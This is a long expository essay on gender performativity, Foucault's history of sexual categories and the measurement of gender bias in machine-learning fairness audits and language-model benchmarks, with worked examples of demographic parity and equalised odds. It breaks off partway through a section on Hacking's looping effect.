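# Gender performativity and queer theory in the evaluation of machine-learning fairness

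## Fairness measures and the gender labels they need

Machine-learning fairness is the study of whether computer systems that learn from data treat some groups of people worse than others. Employers use such systems to screen applicants, and banks use them to decide on loans. Researchers test for unfairness by sorting people, or words that refer to people, into groups and comparing what the system does with each group. For gender, the groups are usually men and women.

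Two thinkers from outside computer science give reasons to question sorting people by gender. Judith Butler, an American philosopher, argued that people produce gender by repeating certain acts under social norms, rather than expressing a gender that already existed. This claim is called performativity. Michel Foucault, a French philosopher and historian, argued that institutions created modern sexual identities by classifying people. Both are central to queer theory, a body of scholarship dating from about 1990 that questions fixed categories of gender and sexuality and the norms behind them.

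If gender labels are unstable, or if the act of labelling partly creates them, what does a fairness score show? The following sections are organised by kind of evidence, from theory to experiment. They all assume some knowledge of how the scores work, and most of the arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand.

### From data to a decision

A machine-learning model is a rule that a computer fits to examples. Suppose an employer has files on several thousand past applicants. Each file records features (X), such as schooling, earlier jobs and test results, and an outcome (Y), such as whether the person did well in the job. Training adjusts the rule until its predictions match the known outcomes as closely as possible. The model then uses a new applicant's features to calculate a score, and the employer interviews everyone who scores above a set threshold. The decision, written Ŷ, is 1 for selected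 and 0 for rejected.

A fairness measure compares outcomes across the values of a recorded variable called the protected attribute, A, which here is gender. An employer can't ensure that a model ignores gender by deleting the gender column before training. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) explain in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that other features often predict the missing one, so the model can sort by gender without ever seeing it. A tester needs the gender labels to find out whether this has happened, even if the model never uses them.

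### Demographic parity and equalised odds

Demographic parity is the simplest of the common measures. It holds when the system selects the same share of each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = man) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = woman)

P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "among those for whom". Suppose a screening tool handles 1,000 applicants, 600 listed as men in the employer's records and 400 as women. The tool selects 180 of the recorded men and 80 of the recorded women. The selection rates are 180/600 = 30% and 80/400 = 20%, so demographic parity fails by 10 percentage points.

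Hardt and his co-authors think this a poor test. An employer could pass it by taking qualified men and unqualified women, as long as the percentages matched. And where the outcome really is more common in one group, even a model that predicted every case correctly would fail. Their alternative is equalised odds, which compares only people with the same outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = man, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = woman, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1

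With y = 1 the formula compares true positive rates (of those who would do well, how many does the tool select?). With y = 0 it compares false positive rates (of those who would do badly, how many does it select anyway?). The 1,000 applicants might divide like this:

| | Would do well | Of these, selected | Would do badly | Of these, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded men | 240 | 144 | 360 | 36 |
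| Recorded women | 80 | 48 | 320 | 32 |

The tool selects 60% of the people who would do well and 10% of the people who would do badly, in both groups. The same 260 selections that fail the other test by ten points therefore satisfy equalised odds exactly. Which result to believe depends largely on how much one trusts the record of who does well. If managers have underrated women for years, the table's count of 80 women who would do well is too low, and checking equalised odds will not reveal the error.

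Both measures depend on which gender label each person has. Take one selected woman who would do well, and suppose the file had listed her as a man. The number of women would fall from 400 to 399 and the number of selected women from 80 to 79, while the number of men would rise from 600 to 601 and the number of selected men from 180 to 181. Every number in both selection rates would change, as would four of the eight cells in the table above.

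The formulas also don't depend on where the gender labels came from. Hardt and colleagues call their measure "oblivious" because it depends only on the joint distribution of prediction, outcome and protected attribute. They meant that it doesn't use the model's inner workings or the other features, but it doesn't use how the gender labels were collected either. Suppose one employer asked applicants for their gender and another had a clerk guess it from first names. If both had the same counts for each combination of prediction, outcome and gender, every oblivious measure would give them the same score.

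Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, files both measures under group fairness, which compares statistics across groups that somebody has defined in advance. (Counterfactual fairness, under which a person's prediction must stay the same in an imagined world where that person's gender differs, belongs to a separate causal family.)

The mathematics does not limit gender to two values, and equalised odds works for an attribute with any number of them. Bian and You (2025) point out in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* that most existing measures are defined for a single protected attribute, usually one with two values, though most could be extended to more. Sample size is a harder obstacle. A third gender category will often contain few people, and Ferrara warns that estimates for small groups vary so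 much that an auditor can easily mistake noise for discrimination. However many categories there are, the formulas still need one recorded value per person at the time of counting.

### The calculation in law

New York City's rules on automated hiring tools use the simpler of these calculations. Employers who use such a tool must have it audited every year, and *§ 5-301 Bias Audit* gives a worked example. The tool selects 667 of 1,390 male applicants (48%) and 555 of 1,181 female applicants (47%). The auditor divides the lower rate by the higher to get an "impact ratio" of 0.979. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The earlier example of 600 men and 400 women would give 0.67.

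The city's example calculation leaves out another 250 people whose sex or race was unknown, according to a note below it. The rule also lets an auditor omit the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, and a third gender category could easily be that small.

Missing labels are common. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 116 audits published under the New York law, and 83% of them lacked sex or race information for some applicants. Several lacked it for most applicants. No ratio for sex alone fell below 0.8, but about half the audits reported at least one ratio below 0.8 for race or for race and sex combined. The researchers also calculated how much the missing data could change the results. If all the applicants with missing labels belonged to whichever group was under study, 70% of the reported ratios could fall below 0.8.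 If they resembled the applicants with known labels, 28% could. The researchers acknowledge that the first assumption is extreme, but even the second leaves considerable doubt about audits that reported no ratio below 0.8.

### What a gender label can refer to

So far "gender" has meant whatever the employer's file said. Files do not all mean the same thing by it.

A US expert panel defined much of the vocabulary in the National Academies' *Measuring Sex, Gender Identity, and Sexual Orientation* (2022). The panel defines sex as a cluster of bodily traits: genitalia, gonads, chromosomes, hormones and secondary sex characteristics. These traits do not all match in every person, and some can change during a person's life. Gender identity is a person's own sense of being a man, a woman or another gender. Gender expression is how people signal their gender through behaviour and appearance. Legal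 sex and perceived gender also matter for data. Legal sex is the entry in an official record, such as a birth certificate or passport. Perceived gender is the gender that other people attribute to someone in a given setting, for example from a name or a face.

Language brings in another sense. Grammatical gender is a way of sorting nouns by which articles and adjectives agree with them, as when French makes a table feminine. Cao and Daumé (2019), in *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, a study of how software works out who a pronoun refers to, keep it apart from three things that people easily confuse with it:

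- referential gender, which a speaker marks when talking about a particular person, as English does with "he" and "she";
- lexical gender, which is part of a word's meaning, as in "mother", whether or not any actual mother is in question;
- social gender, the roles and traits that a society expects of men and women.

None of these maps one-to-one onto another. Some men who perform in drag are called "she" on stage and "he" off it. Many English speakers who hear "My cousin is a librarian" will infer that the cousin is a woman, although neither the grammar nor the word "cousin" indicates the cousin's gender.

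The same person can have different values for different gender labels. For example, a trans woman in Britain may have been recorded as male at birth but now hold a gender recognition certificate, which changes her gender in law. She identifies as female, her certificate records her as female, and her colleagues perceive her as a woman and call her "she". In April 2025, the UK Supreme Court ruled that "sex" in the Equality Act 2010, Britain's main anti-discrimination law, means biological sex (*Press Summary of For Women Scotland Ltd v The Scottish Ministers*, 2025). For the purposes of that Act she is therefore not a woman, despite her certificate. She can still bring a claim for sex discrimination if an employer treats her worse because he perceives her as a woman. If an auditor checking that employer's hiring software has only one column, headed "sex", that column would have to record perceived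 gender to catch this kind of discrimination, which is not what the Act means by the word.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025) that the accuracy of data depends on the purpose for which it was collected, so requiring the gender column to be accurate does not settle what it should record. The case concerned an Iranian who obtained refugee status in Hungary by relying on medical certificates of a male gender identity, but whom the asylum authority then registered as female. If the purpose was to identify the person, the entry would appear to refer to the gender that the person lives in.

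Hungary's supreme court later ruled differently on another database, the population register. Szabó (2026), in *Clash between gender data vs Hungarian personal data register*, reports that the judges read the register's "sex" field as sex at birth because it is copied from birth records, and so found no error to correct in a trans woman's entry. Szabó advised the claimant's lawyer and considers the ruling a breach of EU law. The two sides disagreed about what the same field recorded.

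Research data have the same weakness. The National Academies panel found that most surveys and forms use a single question for both sex and gender. The question sometimes mentions sex, sometimes gender, and sometimes neither. The panel describes a two-step alternative that asks separately for sex assigned at birth and current gender identity. Someone using an older dataset with a column of Ms and Fs often cannot tell whether respondents were reporting their sex or their gender.

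### Benchmarks, templates and word probabilities

A system that writes text does not usually select applicants, so testers need something other than selection rates. They compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule.

The scoring often relies on the probabilities a language model assigns to words. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) explains that, given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every word that could come next (strictly, to every token, which may be a word or a piece of one). In the book's example, a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To write, the model draws a word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive words gives the probability of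 a whole sentence.

The probabilities come from training on enormous amounts of existing text, so they reflect the patterns in that text. One of the textbook's examples is "The professor said that", followed by "he". A model trained on enough sentences like this may learn to link professors with male pronouns.

Testers bring such links to light with templates, test sentences with a slot into which they place different identity words. *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions* (2025) includes a typical set. One template yields sentences such as "My sister works as a nurse", and the words for the slot come from two lists, with "he", "brother" and "grandpa" on the male one and "she", "sister" and "grandma" on the female one. A tester can then compare

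P(nurse | My sister works as a) with P(nurse | My brother works as a)

If the first were 0.06 and the second 0.01, the model would have linked nursing with the female word six times as strongly. The method is attractive mainly because the two sentences are otherwise identical, so the gendered word must account for the difference. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) calls templates the dominant way of measuring bias in language models, though it also describes a shift towards longer tasks such as writing stories.

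*ProText* (2026) sorts current gender-bias benchmarks into three families: template-based, completion-based and choice-based. In a completion test, the model continues an opening phrase and the tester scores the text it produces, for instance for hostile language. In a choice test, the model picks from set options. The scoring rule can matter as much as the test items. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) uses two rules, the probability a model gives to words such as "he", "she" and "they", and the share of runs in which it chooses each one. The two rules can give different results. A model that gives "he" a probability of 51% and "she" 49% is almost balanced by the first rule, but if it always outputs its most likely word, it will choose "he" every time.

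Templates don't describe real people, so no one's gender can be recorded incorrectly. They still depend on gender labels, because whoever compiled the word lists decided which words count as male and female. Labeling "sister" as female is uncontroversial, at least as a matter of lexical gender. Pronouns are less straightforward, given that Cao and Daumé avoid mapping them to a gender.

*Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) draws on a set of 360 sentence templates and has models fill a blank with either a masculine or a feminine pronoun. Offering only two pronouns is reasonable for the paper's stated aim, which is to see how far the models have absorbed the norms of the "dominant gender binary". However, the test doesn't measure how the same models handle a person who goes by "they".

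## Butler's theory that gender is performed

Butler, who uses the pronoun "they", developed the theory of performativity in an essay, *Performative Acts and Gender Constitution* (1988), and two books, *Gender Trouble* (1990) and *Bodies That Matter* (1993). Some readers took the theory to mean that people choose their gender, others that bodies consist of nothing but words. Butler denied both. The origin of the word "performative" helps explain these denials.

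### Words that do things

The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin explained the term "performative" in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962). He noticed that some sentences don't report anything. A wedding guest who tells a friend "they got married" is describing an event and could be wrong about it. When the bride says "I do", her words are part of getting married rather than a description of it. Austin called the guest's sentence constative and the bride's performative. Bets, apologies and the naming of ships are also performative, and although they can't be false, they can fail. If a passer-by smashes a bottle on the bow and shouts out a name, the ship doesn't get that name, because the passer-by has no authority to name it.

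Jacques Derrida, a French philosopher, argued in "Signature Event Context" (1972) that the bride's words work because they repeat a formula other people already recognise. Nobody could open a meeting with a phrase that no one had heard before. Austin had set aside words spoken on stage as a hollow, special case. Derrida replied that an actor can say "I do" in a play for the same reason that a bride can say it in earnest, which is that both are repeating an existing line. Speakers still have intentions, but those intentions don't control everything that their words do.

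Butler illustrates this with a judge. A judge's ruling binds people because the judge cites the law, though its force seems to come from the judge's will. Each citation also adds a little to the law's authority. Similarly, in Butler's theory of gender, people give a norm its force by repeating it, and afterwards the norm looks as if it had been there all along.

### How acts could produce a gender

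In the 1988 essay, Butler argues that a person's voice, clothes and way of moving create the appearance of an inner gender. This reverses the ordinary view, which Butler calls the expressive model, that each person has an inner gender and expresses it in these ways.

Butler's argument starts from Simone de Beauvoir's remark that one is not born a woman but becomes one. Butler holds that this happens through acts. A girl learns to sit, speak, dress and take up space in certain ways, and she repeats these acts daily for years. Because the acts follow a pattern, she and the people around her infer that they have a stable inner source. Butler therefore defines gender as "an identity instituted through a stylized repetition of acts", and treats the inner gender as a belief that the repetition produces.

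If that is right, there is no earlier identity to check the acts against. A gentle man isn't expressing his masculinity badly, because no masculinity existed before his acts for them to express. *Gender Trouble* makes the same point by drawing on Friedrich Nietzsche's denial that there is a doer behind the deed. Butler is arguing against essentialism, the view that members of a category share a fixed inner or bodily nature that makes them members.

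People keep repeating the acts partly because others punish those who don't. Butler gives the example of a man in women's clothes. An audience may applaud him on stage, yet the same people may react with fear or violence if he sits next to them on the bus home. In the theatre they can tell themselves that it is only an act, but the bus has no convention that lets them do so. Butler concludes that his gender on the bus is as real as anyone else's.

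This argument describes how repeated acts could create the appearance of an inner gender, but it doesn't rule out that something inner also contributes. Acting shyly may make a shy child shyer, yet few people would conclude that the child had no shy temperament to begin with. Butler does say that the essay isn't a comprehensive theory of what gender is or how people come to have one.

### Sex, and the norm that links it to gender and desire

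Many feminists of the time took sex to be a fact about the body and gender to be what a culture makes of that fact. Butler thinks this distinction treats the body as a blank surface for culture to write on. The concept of sex has its own history, including long disputes over which trait should determine whether someone is male or female. A critic who grants that society shapes part of sex but insists that the rest is natural must draw a line between the two parts, which is another act of classification.

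Judith Butler argues that nobody refers to a sexed body without using some concept of sex, and that the concept affects what people then do to the body. The clearest cases are infants whose genitals look neither typically male nor typically female. Surgeons have operated on many of them to make their genitals look like one or the other. Kakoliris (2025), in *Judith Butler on Gender Performativity*, summarizes the theory as the claim that performative acts socially construct both sex and gender. This common summary can easily suggest more than Butler asserts. *Bodies That Matter* grants that bodies eat, sleep, fall ill and die, and that one can concede hormonal and chromosomal differences. It also explicitly says that tying sexual difference to language is not the same as saying that language causes it.

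*Gender Trouble* also connects sex with sexuality through what Butler calls the heterosexual matrix, a norm under which a person's sex, gender and desire should line up. For example, someone with a female body should be a feminine woman who desires men. People who fit the norm are "intelligible", meaning that others know at once how to place them. A lesbian, an effeminate man and a trans man each depart from it at a different point. Others may treat such people as failures or fakes and at worst, Butler writes, call their humanness into question.

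Butler had seen how this affected relatives. In the 1999 preface to *Gender Trouble*, Butler mentions an uncle who spent his life in a Kansas institution because of his anomalous anatomy, and gay cousins who had to leave their homes.

Later scholars usually call the broader pattern heteronormativity, the treatment of heterosexuality, and the two genders it presumes, as normal and the default. Butler thinks heterosexuality and the division into two genders support each other. A society that organises kinship around marriage between men and women needs people to fall into two distinct kinds, each with a "natural" attraction to the other. Butler takes from Foucault the idea that norms help to produce the people they govern.

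### "It's a girl"

Butler's example is the announcement at a birth or an ultrasound scan. A midwife looks at a newborn's genitals and says "It's a girl." This statement is a report, which can be wrong, but it is also a performative, because it turns an "it" into a "she" and starts a process that Butler calls "girling".

The process needs many people. The parents choose a name, a clerk enters F on a birth certificate, relatives buy clothes, and a few years later a teacher asks the girls to line up on the left. Each repeats the midwife's announcement, mostly without thinking. *The need in thinking*, an essay in the journal Radical Philosophy, describes the first announcement as readying the baby for a lifetime of similar directives. In time the girl says "I'm a girl" herself. According to Butler, she never matches the ideal completely, which is one reason the repetition doesn't stop.

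Butler also says that "It's a girl!" anticipates "I pronounce you man and wife." Butler mentions a cartoon in which the announcement is "It's a lesbian!" The joke works because nobody declares a newborn's sexuality, although most people who hear "It's a girl" already assume one.

Parts of Butler's theory can be tested by experiment. In *The Professor of Parody* (The New Republic, 1999), Martha Nussbaum, an American philosopher and a severe critic of Butler, cites studies of how adults treat infants. Adults tend to bounce a baby they believe is a boy and cuddle the same baby if they believe it is a girl. They hear the "boy's" crying as anger and the "girl's" as fear. Nussbaum complains, fairly, that Butler takes no interest in such findings, which support part of the theory. They show that the label changes how adults behave, but not how much that behaviour contributes to the child's later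 sense of being a girl.

### Performance and performativity

Butler thinks that nobody is ever in a position to choose a gender, because the person choosing would first have to exist without one. Children learn to say "I" among people who already call them "he" or "she". The most common misreading of the theory is that people pick their gender. Butler describes this misreading with some irony as the idea that someone wakes up, looks through the closet for the gender of choice, wears it for the day and puts it back at night.

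In Butler's usage, a performance is a bounded act by a performer, such as a drag show. Performativity is the repetition of norms that existed before the performer, limit what the performer can do, and continue after the show. A drag queen chooses her wig and song but not what counts as feminine in her city, and the audience would not understand the act without that shared idea of femininity.

Butler is partly to blame for the confusion. In the 1988 essay, Butler draws heavily on theatre and ends by calling gender "what is put on", daily and incessantly. *Gender Trouble* then used drag as an example, and many readers mistook it for the whole theory, as Butler later acknowledged. But constraint was part of the theory from the beginning. In the same 1988 sentence, Butler says that people put gender on "under constraint", and the essay also rejects the idea that gender is a merely individual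 choice.

### How a repeated norm can change

Such a norm depends on people continuing to repeat it in roughly the same way, but they never repeat it exactly. For Butler, these variations allow the norm to change, much as a language changes without any speaker deciding to change it.

The word "queer" is the main example in *Bodies That Matter*. It hurt people because earlier speakers had used it to shame, and each new speaker drew on that history. Activists then began to call themselves queer in protest and with pride. With enough repetition, the word acquired these new associations while keeping the old ones. Butler points out that a word's past limits what later speakers can do with it, and that some slurs seem hard to reclaim.

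Drag can work in a similar way. By exaggerating femininity, a performer may make an audience notice how much effort ordinary femininity takes. But Butler warns that drag may not have this effect, and that some parodies leave people more attached to the ideal. The theory explains how a norm can change but doesn't predict which variations will spread, so it is hard to test against history.

### Nussbaum's objections

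Nussbaum thinks Butler's theory has less substance than the prose suggests. John Stuart Mill had already called the nature of women "an eminently artificial thing" in 1869, and feminists such as Catharine MacKinnon and Nancy Chodorow had given fuller accounts of how societies maintain gender. She grants Butler one relatively original idea, that once gender is separated from sex, there need not be exactly two genders. She also doubts that Austin's account helps much, because it deals with a certain class of sentences, whereas gender also involves dress and gesture. She points out that Butler reads Austin poorly too, treating marriage as the model for all performatives when it was one of his dozens of examples. This misreading doesn't undermine Butler's main argument, which needs only Derrida's point about repetition.

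Nussbaum's objection about agency is more serious. She asks what part of a person is left to resist social power if that power forms the whole personality. She thinks that infants are born with desires for food, comfort and understanding, and that these desires help explain how people later come to act for themselves. Butler answers that norms both restrict people and enable them to act, somewhat as children have to learn a language they didn't invent before they can say anything new in it. This explains how people are able to resist better than it explains why they want to, and on the question of why, Nussbaum seems to have the stronger case.

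Nussbaum also asks why subverting a norm is good. A libertarian student of hers wanted to know why he couldn't use these ideas to resist taxes or anti-discrimination law. Other students might rip down the posters of the lesbian and gay law students' association, which would also be subversive. Nussbaum adds that justice fits Butler's description of gender, because children learn it by repetition and other people enforce it. Butler would need a theory of what people owe each other to explain why one norm deserves subversion and another doesn't.

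Butler took up the general form of this charge in the 1999 preface to *Gender Trouble*. There Butler conceded that nobody can oppose existing gender norms without some view of how things ought to be, but declined to prescribe which ways of living a gender are right. Butler came closer to a standard in *Question of Social Transformation*, an essay in *Undoing Gender* (2004), by asking how gender norms "constrain and enable life" and which lives they make livable. By that standard, the treatment of the uncle in Kansas would be wrong, as would tearing down the posters if that drives gay students away. The standard gives little guidance when a change makes life more livable for some people and less livable for others.

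Nussbaum's last charge is quietism. She says that Butler offers small private acts of mockery in place of the campaigns that reformed rape law and created the law of sexual harassment. She adds that she knows of no attempt by Butler to correct admirers who treat drag as daring politics. This is unfair to the 1993 book, in which Butler says that drag is not always subversive and discusses the public protests of AIDS activists, who staged mass "die-ins" to demand government action. But Butler says little in either book about how to change laws, which matter even on Butler's own terms. Same-sex couples held weddings long before any government recognised them. Their vows repeated the old formula with a variation, as the theory describes, but they failed in law, like the passer-by's attempt to name the ship, until courts and legislatures gave them legal force.

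### Transgender lives

Jay Prosser, a literary scholar, objected in *Second Skins* (1998) that queer theory had made transgender people a symbol of gender's instability. Many transsexual people want to be men or women and get on with their lives, not to expose gender as a performance. In Austin's terms, Prosser says, they seek to be constative. He also thinks Butler neglects how people experience their own bodies. People who seek surgery often describe a long-standing sense of having the wrong body, which an account based on outward acts does little to explain.

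The Canadian sociologist Viviane Namaste argued in *Invisible Lives* (2000) that theorists wrote a great deal about drag on stage and very little about how transsexual people get medical care, a bed in a shelter or usable identity papers.

Butler has largely accepted the criticism. In a 2014 interview with the writer Cristan Williams, they said of *Gender Trouble*, "I did not think well enough about trans issues", and added that they had never meant to call a person's felt sense of gender unreal. *Undoing Gender* covers some of what Namaste had found missing, including the psychiatric diagnosis that many trans people needed to get treatment. Butler criticises the diagnosis as demeaning but recognises that people depend on it. In *Who's Afraid of Gender?* (2024), Butler wrote that the original theory seemed questionable in several ways, particularly in light of trans and materialist criticism.

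*Undoing Gender* also discusses the case that fits the theory worst, that of David Reimer, a Canadian boy who lost his penis in a botched circumcision in the 1960s. On the advice of the psychologist John Money, his parents raised him as a girl. Despite a new name, new clothes and years of supervision, he began to live as a boy in his teens. Butler declines to treat the case as proof for either side and points to the constant examinations that Reimer endured, which made his upbringing far from ordinary. That caution is reasonable for a single case, but the case still counts against any version of the theory in which announcement and repetition are enough to give a child a gender identity.

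### Sex as a biological category

Some philosophers reject Butler's treatment of sex altogether. Alex Byrne, in *Trouble with Gender* (2023), defends defining females as organisms whose development leads towards producing large reproductive cells, and males as those whose development leads towards producing small ones. This definition also applies to hens and holly trees, which have no social norms. Kathleen Stock, in *Material Girls* (2021), considers several biological definitions, including one that uses a cluster of bodily traits, as the National Academies panel does. She argues that under each definition, the great majority of people are clearly female or clearly male.

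Nussbaum agrees with Butler that people could have classified bodies in many other ways, but argues that bodily categories can be useful. In her example, women who play basketball were right to reject myths about female weakness and also right to demand research on women's injuries, and that research needs a bodily category.

In *Who's Afraid of Gender?* Butler rejects the charge of denying that sex exists, and argues that biological and social causes interact in forming a body. Few biologists would disagree. But the earlier argument draws its conclusion too quickly. We need a concept of sex to talk about sex, just as we need a concept of a river to talk about rivers, but it doesn't follow that the concept has shaped the thing. Showing that it has requires evidence in each case, such as surgery on infants or different food and exercise for boys and girls. Byrne and Stock can accept all of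 that evidence and keep their definitions.

The definitions don't settle what officials should write down. In January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that defines a female as a person belonging, at conception, to the sex that produces the large reproductive cell. Butler attacked the order in the London Review of Books that April. Officials have no practical way to apply such a definition directly, so they rely on a birth certificate, and whoever filled it in usually went by the appearance of the baby's genitals.

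### What follows for a recorded label

A gender column can record something real even if gender is performed, as Butler argues. Marriage exists only because people say certain words and clerks register them, yet a couple is either really married or not, and a statistician can count marriages and test whether banks treat married applicants better. Butler asks why people assume that social constructions are artificial and dispensable, when nobody could live without some of them.

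Butler writes in the 1988 essay that genders "can be neither true nor false", meaning that no way of acting is a truer expression of an inner gender than another. An entry in a gender column can still be an error, because whether an applicant ticked F and a clerk typed M is a question of fact. So is what gender an interviewer took the applicant to be.

In *Bodies That Matter*, Butler calls it politically necessary to keep using words such as "women" and "gay", provided that people keep asking whom the words leave out. Butler's theory also doesn't imply that a form should offer any particular number of genders. Butler writes that the promise of drag does not lie in multiplying genders, "as if a sheer increase in numbers would do the job".

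The theory does give a reason not to infer one attribute from another. For example, software that fills in "husband" for the spouse of everyone recorded as F treats recorded sex as a guide to desire, which builds in the norm that Butler describes. The theory also gives a reason to state who recorded a label and when, because the acts that the label summarises may differ between home and work or change over time.

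Researchers can still measure gender bias without knowing what gender ultimately is. In the infant studies that Nussbaum cites, only the adults' belief about the baby's gender changed, so that belief must account for the difference in how they handled the baby. A template test that replaces "brother" with "sister" has the same design.

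## Foucault's history of sexuality categories and how official categories change

Butler took the idea that norms help to produce people from Michel Foucault, who reached it by reading what European priests, doctors, judges and teachers wrote about sex over three centuries. Because his claims are partly about records, other historians can check them. Readers can also test the idea on categories that officials have changed within living memory.

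### The repressive hypothesis

In *The History of Sexuality*, volume 1 (1976), Foucault argues that from the seventeenth century on, European institutions asked people about sex more and more often and wrote down the answers. He grants that authorities banned words and punished acts over the same period. But he rejects the familiar account, which he calls the "repressive hypothesis," that Europeans talked fairly openly about sex until a prudish middle class imposed silence in the seventeenth century, and that they have been trying to break that silence ever since.

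Foucault starts with Catholic confession. After the Council of Trent, which reformed the Church in the sixteenth century, priests gradually stopped asking blunt questions about sexual positions and touches, yet they expected penitents to report more than before, including desires and dreams. Foucault admits that most believers confessed too rarely for this to affect them much. In the eighteenth century, governments came to see population as a source of wealth, so officials studied birth rates, ages at marriage and contraception. Schools planned dormitories and bedtimes with pupils' sexuality in mind, though teachers supposedly never mentioned it.

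In 1867 a girl's parents in the French village of Lapcourt reported a farm labourer for obtaining what Foucault calls a few caresses from her. The mayor told the gendarmes, who took the man to a judge, who sent him to a doctor and then to two more experts. They measured his skull, questioned him about his thoughts and habits, and published their report. They cleared him of any crime, but he spent the rest of his life shut away in a hospital. Foucault treats the incident as trivial, and the philosopher Linda Alcoff has rightly criticised him for ignoring what it may have been like for the girl. The case still illustrates his point about procedure, because the experts were trying to establish what kind of man the labourer was, not only what he had done.

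### From forbidden acts to a kind of person

Foucault's most influential passage describes how older church and civil law treated sodomy as a type of forbidden act, on the same list as adultery and rape. Nineteenth-century psychiatrists instead described "the homosexual", a person with a characteristic childhood, body and temperament, whose sexuality influenced everything he did. They defined him less by his acts than by his feelings, which they took to be a reversal of masculine and feminine. Foucault writes that "the sodomite had been a temporary aberration; the homosexual was now a species", and he dates the change to an article that the German psychiatrist Carl Westphal published in 1870.

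Foucault concludes from this that power produces things as well as forbidding them. He uses "power" to mean mainly the many unequal relationships, such as those between doctor and patient or parent and child, rather than a ruler's orders. A doctor who believes in a condition questions patients about it and records their answers as symptoms. Other doctors, judges and relatives then know what to look for, and the patients may come to see themselves in the same terms.

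Parts of Foucault's account are hard to test. Doctors and teachers campaigned against masturbation in children for nearly two centuries without stopping it. Foucault suspects that this failure was useful because it gave adults a reason to keep watching children. He adds that often no one designs such strategies. If a campaign extends control whether or not it succeeds, it is difficult to say what evidence would count against his claim.

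Naming a kind of person is also not enough to produce one. The same psychiatrists wrote about "mixoscopophiles" and "auto-monosexualists", and hardly anyone has ever identified as either. "Homosexual" may have lasted because the people it described had a use for it. They demanded that their nature be recognized as legitimate, often in the same vocabulary that doctors had used to disqualify them. Foucault calls this "reverse discourse".

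However, the men being classified supplied some of the categories themselves, before Westphal's article, and they did so to win a legal argument. Karl Heinrich Ulrichs, a German lawyer attracted to men, began publishing pamphlets in 1864 arguing that men like him had a female soul in a male body, so the law should not punish them. The writer Karl Maria Kertbeny coined the word "homosexual" and used it in print in 1869 to attack Prussia's sodomy law. Psychiatrists read Ulrichs and borrowed from him.

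### Herculine Barbin

Barbin was registered as a girl at birth. She grew up among nuns and schoolgirls in western France, became a teacher in a girls' school and fell in love with Sara, the headmistress's daughter. After she confided in a priest and a doctor examined her, a court changed her legal sex to male in 1860. Now registered as Abel, Barbin lived alone and unhappily until he killed himself in 1868. A specialist in forensic medicine published part of his memoirs in 1874, and Foucault republished them in 1978.

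In his preface to Herculine Barbin's memoirs, later included in *Herculine Barbin dite Alexina B*, Foucault places the case in a longer legal history. Medieval law accepted that some people had both sexes. The father or godfather chose one at baptism, and the person could confirm or reverse the choice at marriageable age. After that the choice was final, and anyone who changed again risked condemnation for sodomy. From the eighteenth century, doctors and jurists increasingly held that everybody had one true sex, which ambiguous anatomy might hide. An expert now had to identify it, and the individual could no longer choose.

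The 1860 ruling ended Barbin's career and a love affair without changing anything in Barbin's body. In a review of *Herculine Barbin, Mes souvenirs*, Andrea Rossi (2013) finds it ironic that the law had stood in the way of Barbin's desire for women because she was a woman, yet Barbin could not live out that desire once officially a man. Barbin wrote, "I would be a detestable husband".

Foucault describes Barbin's school years as a happy limbo without an identity. Butler objected in *Gender Trouble* that this romanticised Barbin's life, and Intersex Day's *Starry, Starry Night* repeats the criticism. Rossi's account supports Butler, since it mentions adolescent nightmares and embarrassment about looking unfeminine. Rossi also accepts that the case may be too exceptional to serve as a model. The case is good evidence that a change of label can wreck a life, but courts have considered the sex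 of very few people.

### Sexual identities before the psychiatrists

Some historians think homosexual identity emerged at least a century earlier than Foucault claimed. Rictor Norton, in *Mother Clap's Molly House* (1992), describes the London taverns where "mollies" met in the early eighteenth century. They had their own slang, called each other by women's names and held mock weddings. When officers arrested one of them in 1726, he told them he saw no crime in using his own body as he pleased. In 1821 the Yorkshire landowner Anne Lister, who had not learned to describe herself from psychiatrists, wrote in her diary, "I love and only love the fairer sex".

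Records from Renaissance Florence support Foucault. In *Forbidden Friendships* (1996), Michael Rocke found that a court set up to police sodomy implicated as many as 17,000 men between 1432 and 1502, in a city of around 40,000 people. That is far too many men to have been a distinct minority, and many of them later married.

David Halperin, a historian of sexuality, argued in "Forgetting Foucault" (1998) that Foucault was only comparing how law and medicine defined people, and never denied that earlier people had sexual identities. The evidence from London fits this narrower claim but not the wider one, that earlier people had no sexual identities. Still, Foucault's sentence about the species is easy to read in the wider sense.

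The new categories also took a long time to spread. *Theories of "Sexuality" in Natural Language Processing Bias Research* (Hobbs, 2025) follows the historian Jonathan Ned Katz in dating the popular idea of sexuality as an identity to the early twentieth century. According to *Post-anti-identitarianism* (Nichols, 2022), Benjamin Kahan argues that the division of everyone into homosexual and heterosexual became truly dominant only in the 1980s and 1990s, and began to weaken almost at once.

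### The looping effect

The Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking explained how a classification can change the people it describes. Hacking (2007) traces the idea to a talk he gave in 1983, and he presented it to general readers in *Making Up People* (2006), published in the London Review of Books. In what he calls the looping effect, people change in response to how experts classify them, so the experts have to revise the classification, which changes the people again.

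Ian Hacking's main example is multiple personality. Around 1970 a few American psychiatrists began to diagnose it in patients who typically had two or three personalities. Within a decade the average was 17. Therapists had learned to draw out more personalities, the public had learned from talk shows what to expect, and patients recovered the memories of childhood abuse that the theory predicted.

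Hacking separates two claims that are easy to run together:

- there were no multiple personalities in 1955 and many in 1985;
- in 1955 this was not "a way to be a person", and in 1985 it was.

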